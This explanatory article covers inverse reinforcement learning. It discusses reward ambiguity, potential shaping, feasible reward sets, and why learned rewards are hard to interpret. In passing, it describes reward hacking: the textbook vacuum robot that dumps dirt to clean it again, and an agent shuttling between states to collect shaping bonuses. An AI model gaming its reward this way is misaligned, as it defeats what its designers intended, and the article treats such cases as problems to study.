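# Limitations of inverse reinforcement learning for reward inference: interpretability, data requirements and overfitting

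## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what a usable reward is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function scores the situations an agent gets into, and IRL assumes that the observed agent, usually a person, acts to score well on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications including helicopter aerobatics, taxi route prediction and robots that move among people without bumping into them. Economists study nearly the same problem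 under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields separately arrived at similar mathematics.

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive for tasks like driving because demonstrating the task is much easier than tuning a reward by hand. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb, speed, the number of lane changes and much else. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the machine drives as they want.

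An algorithm can closely copy a driver's demonstration and still return a reward that is useless for anything else.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot might be in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charging dock in C. Its actions, left and right, each move it one cell, or leave it in place if an end wall blocks the way. The reward is 1 for each time step the robot spends in C and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9.

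A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Under the policy "always go right", cell C has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cell B, one step away, has value 9, and cell A has value 8.1. Under "always go left", C has value 1, because the robot collects one reward before leaving, and the other cells have value 0. No policy does better than "always go right", so it is optimal.

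With three cells the answer is obvious. In larger tasks an algorithm has to plan, and a textbook way to do so is value iteration, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present as one update applied over and over. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess at the value of every state and replaces each guess with the best that a single step of looking ahead can offer,

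V_new(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′) ],

until the numbers stop moving. This requires complete knowledge of the dynamics. It also gets expensive: Rawat and Rust put the cost of one sweep at the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and a grid with N points for each of d continuous variables has N to the power d states. The expense matters here because most IRL algorithms repeat the whole calculation for every reward they consider.

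Suppose we know everything about the corridor except the reward, and we see the robot go right. Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as finding the reward that "best explains" the observed behaviour, given the MDP without its reward and either a set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions) or the expert's whole policy. In this field, "expert" means whoever supplies the behaviour, skilled or not. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, a difficulty that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace back to Russell's 1998 paper. Every algorithm therefore needs a further principle for choosing among these rewards, and the main families of IRL differ mostly in which principle they use.

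### Four ways of choosing a reward

Ng and Russell began with the case in which the learner knows the expert's entire policy. Call the action that the expert takes in each state a₁, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, and let Pₐ be the table under some alternative a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The formula looks worse than it is. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the list of state values under the expert's policy, so the condition amounts to this: the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. In the corridor it boils down to two inequalities. The reward in C must be at least the reward in B, and the reward in A must be no more than 0.1 times the reward in B plus 0.9 times the reward in C.

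Many rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, describes two preferences that Ng and Russell added to choose among them. First, they favoured rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best action. They capped the size of any reward to keep this margin from growing without limit. Second, they favoured rewards that are zero in most states, by subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Both preferences fit into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

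Suppose we run the programme on the corridor with rewards capped at 1. If λ is 0, it returns −1 in A, −1 in B and +1 in C, which gives most of the corridor the largest penalty the cap allows. If λ is 3, it returns 0, 0 and 1, which is the true reward. If λ is 4, it returns zero everywhere. The robot's behaviour is identical in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of λ.

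Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and aimed at matching the expert's performance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit another car and which lane it is in. The value of a policy π then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates:

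value of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value lies within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown true one. The algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, solves the full MDP to get the optimal policy for those weights, and adds this policy to the collection. It stops once the margin drops below ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1−γ)²ε²) times a logarithm, where k is the number of features. Their guarantee covers performance, but they note that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

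Real experts make mistakes, and no sensible reward may make their behaviour exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating behaviour as random, with better paths more likely. Of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those counts. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is

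P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f_ζ adds up the features along it, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. (For tasks with random outcomes Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.) The best weights are those that give the recorded demonstrations the highest likelihood. An optimiser finds them by climbing the gradient

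f̃ − Σ D_s f_s

which is the average feature count in the demonstrations minus the count that the current weights predict. The prediction needs D_s, the expected number of visits to each state. To compute it, the algorithm works backwards from the end states to get action probabilities and then forwards from the start to get visits. This is a close cousin of value iteration, and it has to run again every time the weights change.

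Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, a modest improvement over the 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The learned weights are perhaps more interesting, because Ziebart and colleagues could convert them into seconds, which a taxi driver could dispute. For instance, each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 extra seconds of driving, on top of the effects of the other features.

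The most recent of the four families grew out of an observation about Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In each round, its weights separate the expert from every policy the learner has tried, and that is a classifier's job. (Abbeel and Ng even noted that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, could do the computation.) Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* draws out the parallel: one program learns to tell the expert from the imitator, and the other looks for a policy that passes as the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built the idea into a method that works with neural networks. They wrote IRL as a contest between a policy π and a cost function c, a cost being a reward with its sign reversed:

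minimise over π, maximise over c: E_π[c(s,a)] − E_expert[c(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(c)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a bonus for randomness, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the cost function from becoming too wild. For one choice of ψ the cost becomes the logarithm of a classifier's output D(s,a), the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, and the contest becomes

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

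with λ now setting the size of the entropy bonus. This is the scheme of generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a detector of fakes. The algorithm updates the classifier a little, then improves the policy a little, and repeats. It never solves a planning problem to the end, though it does have to run the policy in the environment at every step.

This makes the reward a by-product. Ho and Ermon intended that, since they asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert must learn a cost function. They had also shown that running IRL without any penalty ψ, and then reinforcement learning on the result, reproduces the expert's distribution of states and actions. Later adversarial methods, the best known being adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), restrict the form of the classifier so that a reward can again be recovered from it.

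### Copying actions and comparing behaviours

Ho and Ermon's question is fair, because behaviour cloning is a much simpler way to imitate. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs, and fits a policy directly. It needs no reward, dynamics or planning. But its errors compound, because a small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy and makes a larger mistake. Ho and Ermon held that compounding error is not an issue for IRL because it fits scores to whole trajectories.

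Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried reward. IRL came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than the three other methods they tried. One of those methods repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. IRL needed fewer demonstrations because it had only 64 weights to learn, whereas this method had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. But that saving came largely from what the experimenters already knew. They gave the IRL algorithm the dynamics and an exact planner, and its 64 features matched the regions in which the true reward was constant.

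Preference-based reward learning also recovers a reward, but from different evidence. A person looks at two behaviours and says which is better, and the usual model takes the probability of choosing behaviour 1 over behaviour 2 to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are their total rewards. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths to choose from. Fitting it takes no planning, because the person has supplied both the alternatives and the verdict. In IRL the alternatives are all the things the expert could have done and did not do, and the algorithm has to work those out for itself. On the other hand, people produce demonstrations in the ordinary course of their lives, whereas somebody has to sit down and make comparisons.

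### The promise

The main reason to choose IRL over behaviour cloning is therefore to obtain the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng made the case for this by calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that much of the field has repeated. They presented this as a presupposition underlying all of reinforcement learning, not as a finding.

This claim has some merit. The corridor robot is rewarded only for reaching the dock. If someone wires the motors backwards, the policy "always go right" drives the robot into the wrong wall, but the reward still describes the task just as well, and a planner that knows about the wiring can use that reward to find the new policy. Arora and Doshi similarly argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy its transitions are, will probably make a learned policy unusable without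 affecting the reward's transferability.

IRL also appealed to AI safety researchers because objectives written by hand can go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A more capable machine with that kind of objective could do real damage. Russell has proposed that machines should learn what people want by observing them, and IRL looked like the natural tool for this. A machine that had learned human objectives could pursue them by better methods than people use, rather than just copying human actions. People could also, in principle, read an explicit objective before anyone switches the machine on.

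Fulfilling this hope would require much more of IRL than most applications do. A route planner with a slightly wrong reward still recommends decent routes. But when a powerful system pursues its objective in situations nobody demonstrated, the reward may be wrong in the cases that matter.

The advantages claimed for IRL often also appear among its difficulties. In slides for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Villin (2024) gave as a reason for doing IRL that it "ensures AI alignment", then listed as challenges robustness, sample efficiency, and estimates that stay non-unique however much data is collected. It is hard to see how IRL could ensure alignment given those challenges. Arora and Doshi count improved generalisation among the main reasons for interest in IRL, but also count generalisability among its primary challenges. These claims contradict each other less than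 they seem to, because the advantages are those of the true reward, which the expert is pursuing, while the difficulties concern the reward that an algorithm recovers.

### Three tests of a usable reward

The promise is worth having only if the recovered reward keeps the good properties of the true one. That gives three things to test.

A person should be able to look at the reward and work out what behaviour it favours and whether that is the behaviour anyone wanted. In an early experiment by Abbeel and Ng, one of them demonstrated five styles of driving in a simulator for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced all five. For the style that avoided collisions, the learned weights were negative for hitting cars and for leaving the road, as one would hope. For another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane,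 −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Read literally, these weights mean that the driver dislikes the right lane nearly twice as much as the left. But the style involved no such preference, and the demonstration held no evidence of one because the driver never left the middle lane. A reward with a few labelled weights is about as easy to read as a reward gets, and it can still mislead. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where the reward has 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, but it is far too large for a person to check by reading it.

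A usable reward should also be learnable from the available demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng needed only two minutes of driving in their simulator, where a person had already reduced the road to 15 features. The Google Maps reward was learned from 110 million trips. Hand-picked features supply human knowledge that a flexible reward function has to learn from data, which is why the figures can differ so much. Ho and Ermon warned that IRL "can easily overfit" a finite set of demonstrations when it can choose any cost function. It can then explain every demonstration perfectly using patterns that are only coincidental.

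Lastly, the reward should produce the intended behaviour outside the conditions in which the algorithm learned it. Suppose that IRL, applied to the corridor robot's behaviour, returns a reward of 0.8 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. This satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. Starting from A, going right is worth 8.9 and staying put is worth 8, so a robot that plans with this reward heads for the dock as the expert did. Now suppose the floor becomes slippery, so that seven moves in ten fail and leave the robot where it was. Under the true reward, going right is still the best policy. Under the learned one, going right from A is worth about 7.5 and staying is still worth 8, so the robot never leaves A to charge. Only the noise in the transitions changed, which is Arora and Doshi's example of a change under which a reward can still work.

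The usual way to score an IRL algorithm would not have revealed the error. Arora and Doshi recommend using inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the expert's policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. They have good reason not to compare the rewards directly, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the optimal behaviour. But the faulty corridor reward has an inverse learning error of zero on the dry floor, where the learning took place.

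## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The faulty corridor reward and the true reward both fit everything the robot does in every cell of the dry corridor, so watching the robot for longer could not have told them apart. This is a problem of identifiability, the extent to which perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour would determine the reward.

A world with two states, L and R, is enough to show the difficulty. The agent has two buttons, "stay", which keeps it in its current state, and "switch", which moves it to the other. The reward is 1 for each step that begins in R and 0 for each that begins in L, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to switch out of L and then stay in R forever. Under that policy R has value 10 and L has value 9, just as cells C and B did in the corridor. Suppose we know how the buttons work, see an expert follow this policy, and want to work out what the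 reward could be.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The reward could be the same everywhere, which makes all policies equally good, or it could be any positive multiple of the true reward.

Behaviour constrains the reward less in states that the expert never visits. Suppose the expert starts in R and only ever presses "stay". If the reward in R is 1, the reward in L could be 0, −50 or any other number up to 1, because the expert would do better to leave only if it were above 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. The reward can vary greatly in states that an optimal expert could reach but doesn't, as long as it never makes a detour worthwhile, and it can be anything in states that nobody could reach.

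The most important change is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it to help engineers who add bonuses to a reward so that an agent learns faster. Careless bonuses backfire. If we paid the agent 2 extra points for each move from L to R, it would do best to shuttle back and forth, which is worth 15.3 from L, whereas entering R once and staying is worth 11. Bonuses in the form of potential shaping never cause this, because the agent pays back on the way out what it gained on the way in.

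Two choices of Φ give the following rewards in the two-state world.

| State and button | True reward | Shaped with Φ = V | Shaped with Φ(L) = 0, Φ(R) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| L, switch | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| R, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R, switch | 1 | −0.9 | −4 |

The same policy is optimal under all three rewards. In the middle column Φ is the value function itself, so Φ(L) = 9 and Φ(R) = 10. Staying in R earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and switching away earns 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9. The sums for L give the same two values, so in both states the better button earns 0 and the other earns −0.9. There is no sign in that column that R is a good state to be in. In the last column the largest payoff is for leaving L, and someone who took it at face value might think the agent enjoys leaving L nine times as much as staying in R.

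The proof takes a few lines, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets it out in much this form. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each Φ after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so shaping lowers the total reward from s₀ by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The agent also cannot come out ahead by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, so it goes too far to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

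The proof does not use the dynamics, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as the bonus is still given for the move from s to s′. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1−γ) everywhere, but only in tasks that never end. If the task can end, a constant bonus rewards the agent for prolonging it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping or rescaling can alter the optimal policy under some dynamics.

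But IRL usually concerns one particular world, where further changes to the reward can leave behaviour the same. If "switch" works only nine times in ten, a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure averages 0.9 per press, and so does a reward of 0 for each success and 9 for each failure. An agent that maximises its average reward acts identically under both, although one rewards success and the other rewards failure. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution.

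### What an expert's randomness reveals

An expert who always takes the best action shows us which action is best, but not by how much. An expert who sometimes takes a worse one shows us more. The standard way to model this is entropy regularisation, in which the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy. Each reward then has exactly one optimal policy, which gives every action some probability:

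π(a | s) = exp( [f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ )

Here f is the reward and V is the value function, including the entropy bonus. With λ = 1, the expert in the two-state world presses the button that takes it to R, or keeps it there, 71% of the time. The natural logarithm of 71/29 is 0.9, which is how much better that button is than the other.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such a policy leaves open. Take any function v that gives each state a number. Then the policy π is optimal for the reward

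f(s,a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

and v is the resulting value function. No other rewards produce π.

The second claim follows from taking logarithms in the formula for the policy and rearranging. Cao and colleagues prove the first with an inequality, but potential shaping gives a shorter argument. When v = 0, the reward is λ log π(a | s). If an agent follows π, its entropy bonus exactly cancels its reward on average, so its total is zero. Any other policy has a negative total, because the average of log π minus the log of that policy's own probabilities is negative unless the two policies match. So π is optimal when v = 0. For other v, the extra terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] are potential shaping with Φ = −v, which changes every policy's total by the same amount and so leaves π optimal.

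In the two-state world, v = 0 gives a reward of −0.34 for the button that leads to R and −1.24 for the other. Setting v(L) = 12.4 and v(R) = 13.4 recovers the true reward. Both choices of v fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, three for each state, because the four action probabilities must sum to one. That leaves 100 dimensions of the reward undetermined, one for each value of v. One of these is harmless because it only adds a constant to the whole reward. If λ is also unknown, the scale of the reward is undetermined too, since doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged.

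Cao and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the expert weighing both the immediate reward and the prospects in the next state, while the policy depends only on their sum. Observing the same expert under different dynamics can separate the two, and so can a deadline. If the expert gets only two presses, and the reward for a press does not depend on when it happens, the probabilities at the second press depend on immediate rewards alone because nothing follows it. On the first press, the expert also considers where it will end up for the second. Comparing the probabilities for the two presses tells us how much better it is to be in R than in L, and from this we can work out the whole reward, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this works in larger worlds if the expert can reach every state by a common time and its actions have varied enough effects. Using a deadline requires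 many recordings of complete episodes, since the policy changes from one step to the next.

### An optimal expert reveals less

As λ shrinks to zero, the expert's probabilities go to 0 and 1 and the information in them disappears. The expert presses "stay" in R every time, whether "switch" is worse by 0.9, by 0.001 or by 900. In place of an exact log-probability for each action, we learn only that the actions the expert did not take are no better. The rewards that make the expert's policy optimal are then all those of the form

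f(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s,a)

where g is zero for the expert's action and any number from zero upwards for the others. In the world with 100 states and 4 actions, v has 100 free values and g has 300. So the behaviour does not pin down a single one of the 400 dimensions. It rules out rewards with a negative g and does nothing else.

This matters even to someone who only wants a good policy. In the two-state world, the expert's policy is still the best under a reward with v = 0, a gap of 0.001 for staying in L and a gap of 900 for switching out of R. But an agent that stays in L forever loses only 0.01 in total under this reward, compared with all 9 points under the true one. Planning algorithms for large tasks seldom find the exact optimum, and one that stopped very slightly short of it could return a policy that never goes to R.

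In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proved that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This is because there are infinitely many ways to rank policies, but an optimal expert can show only finitely many patterns of behaviour.

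### The feasible reward set

One honest response is to report all the candidates. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or equivalently, every reward r for which

value of the expert's policy under r = best achievable value under r

The inequality in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already described such a set for rewards that depend only on the state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors with making the set the thing to estimate, and this has since become the usual framework for theoretical work on IRL. Its appeal is that the set is certain to contain the true reward if the expert really is optimal, but the set also contains the useless rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes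 the freedom to rescale by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The feasible set then becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, but it still contains a reward that is equal everywhere.

Adding a worse demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues assume a declared limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. In the earlier example, the expert starts in R and never leaves, so the reward in L could be −50. Now a second person visits L for one step and comes straight back, and we know that this behaviour falls at most 5 points short of optimal. If the reward in R is 1, the reward in L cannot be below about −4.6, a bound that the expert's behaviour alone could not give us.

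Somebody must know the limits on how far each expert falls short of the best behaviour. These limits also don't rule out a constant reward, which makes all behaviour equally good, so nobody exceeds any limit. Knowing that an expert did at least slightly worse than the best would rule it out, and Lazzati and colleagues' definition of suboptimal experts allows for such a lower limit. They also propose replacing the feasible set with a score for each reward, based on how close the expert's performance comes to the best possible under that reward. They do this partly because the feasible set is so hard to estimate in large worlds. A constant reward also gets a perfect score under this method.

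### Choosing one reward from the set

Most users want a single reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they deal with the risk of choosing the wrong one. "Best-case" methods take any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the true one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the greatest possible loss over all feasible rewards. They need a cap on the size of rewards, since otherwise the greatest loss is infinite, and there is no clear reason to prefer one cap over another. "On-average" methods minimise a weighted average of the loss over the feasible rewards.

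Ng and Russell's preference for large margins is a best-case method with a tie-breaking rule. Suppose we let rewards in the two-state world depend on the button, limit them to between −1 and 1, and leave out the penalty that favours zeros. The rule then returns 1 for staying in R and −1 for everything else, including the switch out of L that the expert always makes, because making L worse makes leaving R a bigger mistake. Preferring a large margin usefully excludes the constant reward, but it also amounts to assuming that the expert's alternatives were as bad as the limits allow, and the expert's behaviour gives no evidence of that.

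Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour, and the usual choice makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely. Although this prior favours no reward in that range, Lazzati and Metelli proved that it can make some policies much likelier than others. If we draw the four rewards in the two-state world at random in this way, "go to R and stay there" and "go to L and stay there" are each optimal in 34% of draws, and "always switch" is optimal in 29%. "Never switch" is optimal in just 3%, since it requires the rewards for staying in L and in R to be nearly equal. Using this prior therefore in effect assumes that experts rarely stay in whichever state they are in.

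Lazzati and Metelli fix this by limiting the values that rewards lead to, rather than the rewards, and setting the limits so that every policy gets an equal share. They then take the centroid, which is the average of all feasible rewards within the limits. For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions in that state. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π(a | s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with v = 0, up to scale.

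That answers the charge of bias, though Lazzati and Metelli treat the distribution as a mathematical tool and do not suggest that real experts' rewards follow it. The result is still rather disappointing. In the two-state world, multiplying the centroid by 0.9 and subtracting 0.9 gives the middle column of the table, so averaging fairly over everything the expert might want gives back a list of what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli saw the effect in simulations on a grid of 100 cells, where they reversed the arrow buttons and planned with the centroid. The resulting agent mostly tried to repeat the expert's button presses, much like an agent they had built to mimic the expert.

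Maximum entropy is neutral between paths, but a model that uses it can still favour some rewards over others. Cao and colleagues argue that the usual formula implicitly sets v to a constant, as if the demonstrator were myopic and cared only about the next reward. In Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study, much of the narrowing came instead from limiting the reward to 22 weights. With so few weights, potential shaping can leave the reward ambiguous only where some combination of features equals a difference in potential. One such feature would be miles driven east minus miles driven west, which is the same for every route between two given addresses, so no trip could reveal its weight. Restricting the features is probably the most defensible way of choosing a reward, because the restriction is a claim about drivers that people can dispute.

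### Ambiguity matters relative to a use

There is no need to choose between two rewards that would lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues turned this into a test. Ambiguity in the reward, however large, is harmless for an application if the application gives the same output for every pair of rewards that the data cannot distinguish.

For an entropy-regularised expert, or a Boltzmann-rational one (whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's optimal value), the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither transformation changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where it was learned. Skalse therefore calls the ambiguity in these models "unproblematic", provided that the expert chooses actions as the model assumes and the reward is used only in that environment.

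For an optimal expert, the result depends on how the expert chooses among equally good actions. If it takes each of the best actions at least some of the time, then any action it never takes must be worse. The expert in the two-state world never stays in L, which rules out the zero reward, and any reward that remains leads to an optimal policy. If the expert instead habitually picks one of several equally good actions, the zero reward is still possible, and a planner that uses it could stay in L. Skalse proved that data from such an expert are in general too ambiguous even for finding an optimal policy.

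Comparisons between behaviours can narrow down the reward more than demonstrations do. Suppose a person compares one step of staying in R with one step of switching out of L. Under the true reward these earn 1 and 0, and in the usual model of noisy choice the person prefers the first 73% of the time. Under the reward in the middle column both earn 0, so the person chooses each half the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparing path fragments of all lengths in this way determines the reward completely, except for transitions that cannot happen. They warn that the result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise, because how often people pick the worse fragment indicates how much better the other one is. If people always picked the better fragment, their choices would reveal less about the reward.

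Skalse's argument seems right for planning, but planning is not the only reason to want to know the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitation, where an inferred reward can be wrong about the demonstrator's intentions and still work, from attempts to understand what someone wants, where it has to be right about them. A planner can use the middle column in place of the true reward, but someone who wants to know whether the agent likes being in R cannot. Even a complete ranking of policies covers only one world, and people ask what someone wants largely to predict what they would do in another. This is a reason to doubt that such a ranking is all there is to wanting something.

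### Ambiguity and sampling error

Everything so far assumed unlimited data. Real demonstrations are finite, which adds a different kind of error. Cao and colleagues separate the two problems by treating IRL as two steps, first estimating the policy from the demonstrations and then finding which rewards fit it.

More data improve the first step. If we watch the random expert make 100 choices in R, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for our estimate of the 71% and about 0.2 for our estimate of the 0.9 gap between the buttons. With 10,000 choices both errors are ten times smaller, but the extra data do not narrow the choice of v at all.

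Overfitting also occurs in the first step. If we watch only five choices in R, there is an 18% chance that we never see the expert press "switch". A flexible reward can then fit the recording perfectly by giving that button a reward of minus infinity. We would soon discover this mistake in a new recording, because the expert would press "switch". But we could not use any recording from this world to distinguish the true reward from the log-probabilities, since both predict 71% and 29%.

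## Why learned rewards are hard to read

Even when demonstrations are plentiful and an algorithm has chosen one of the many rewards that fit them, someone still has to inspect that reward and decide whether to train a machine on it. This inspection can fail even in the two-state world, where the reward consists of only four numbers. The reward shaped by the value function, which gives 0 for the better button and −0.9 for the other, is easy to read but doesn't show that the expert wanted to be in R.

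### What a reader should be able to do

Interpretability is easiest to define relative to a job that a person uses the reward to do. A reward is interpretable for that job if the person can do it well with reasonable effort. One job is to predict the reward of a situation the person has not seen before. Another is to predict how an agent trained on the reward will behave. A third, which matters most for safety, is to notice, before training an agent on it, that the reward favours something nobody wanted.

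A reward can be good for predicting what an agent will do but poor for checking whether the algorithm inferred the right goal. In the two-state world, anyone can look up the shaped reward for a button press and easily see that the agent will press whichever button scores 0, but they have no way to tell whether the algorithm mistook the expert's goal.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed four tests of whether a person has understood a robot's reward. The person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several trajectories, and demonstrates the best behaviour they can. The first two test knowledge of the reward itself, and the last two test knowledge of the behaviour it leads to. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*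 (2023), found a similar split in experimental data. The match between the person's and the robot's features and weights was a separate component from the match between their policies.

Participants in these tests have to learn what the reward is, but none of the tests requires them to judge whether it is the right one.

### The network and the shaping

A learned reward can be hard to read because of how it is represented or because arbitrary potential shaping is mixed into its output. A neural network, for example, computes a score through many multiplications, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. Either problem can occur without the other. The shaped reward in the two-state world is hard to read even though it involves no network. A network that outputs 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere is easy to understand on a small grid, because we can plot its output for every square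 without examining its internals.

Replacing the network with something more readable does not help much if the inputs have no names. *GRACE* (2025), which uses a language model to write rewards as short programs, includes a reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The program adds points when state variable 5 is positive, with the comment that expert states tend to have this property. Another comment describes a bonus for negative values of variable 0, but the code subtracts points for them. A reader could calculate the reward for any state from this program and still not know what the robot is supposed to do.

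### Why labelled weights mislead

Using a weighted sum of named features seems like the obvious way to make a learned reward readable. He, Han and colleagues used one to study payment fraud at Ant International, a digital payments company, in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their features describe each payment, such as its amount and the time since the last one, and include combinations, such as changing cards but keeping the same device after the system has rejected a payment as risky. An analyst can see how much each feature contributed to a payment's score, and He and colleagues report that this helps analysts find suspicious stretches in a record.

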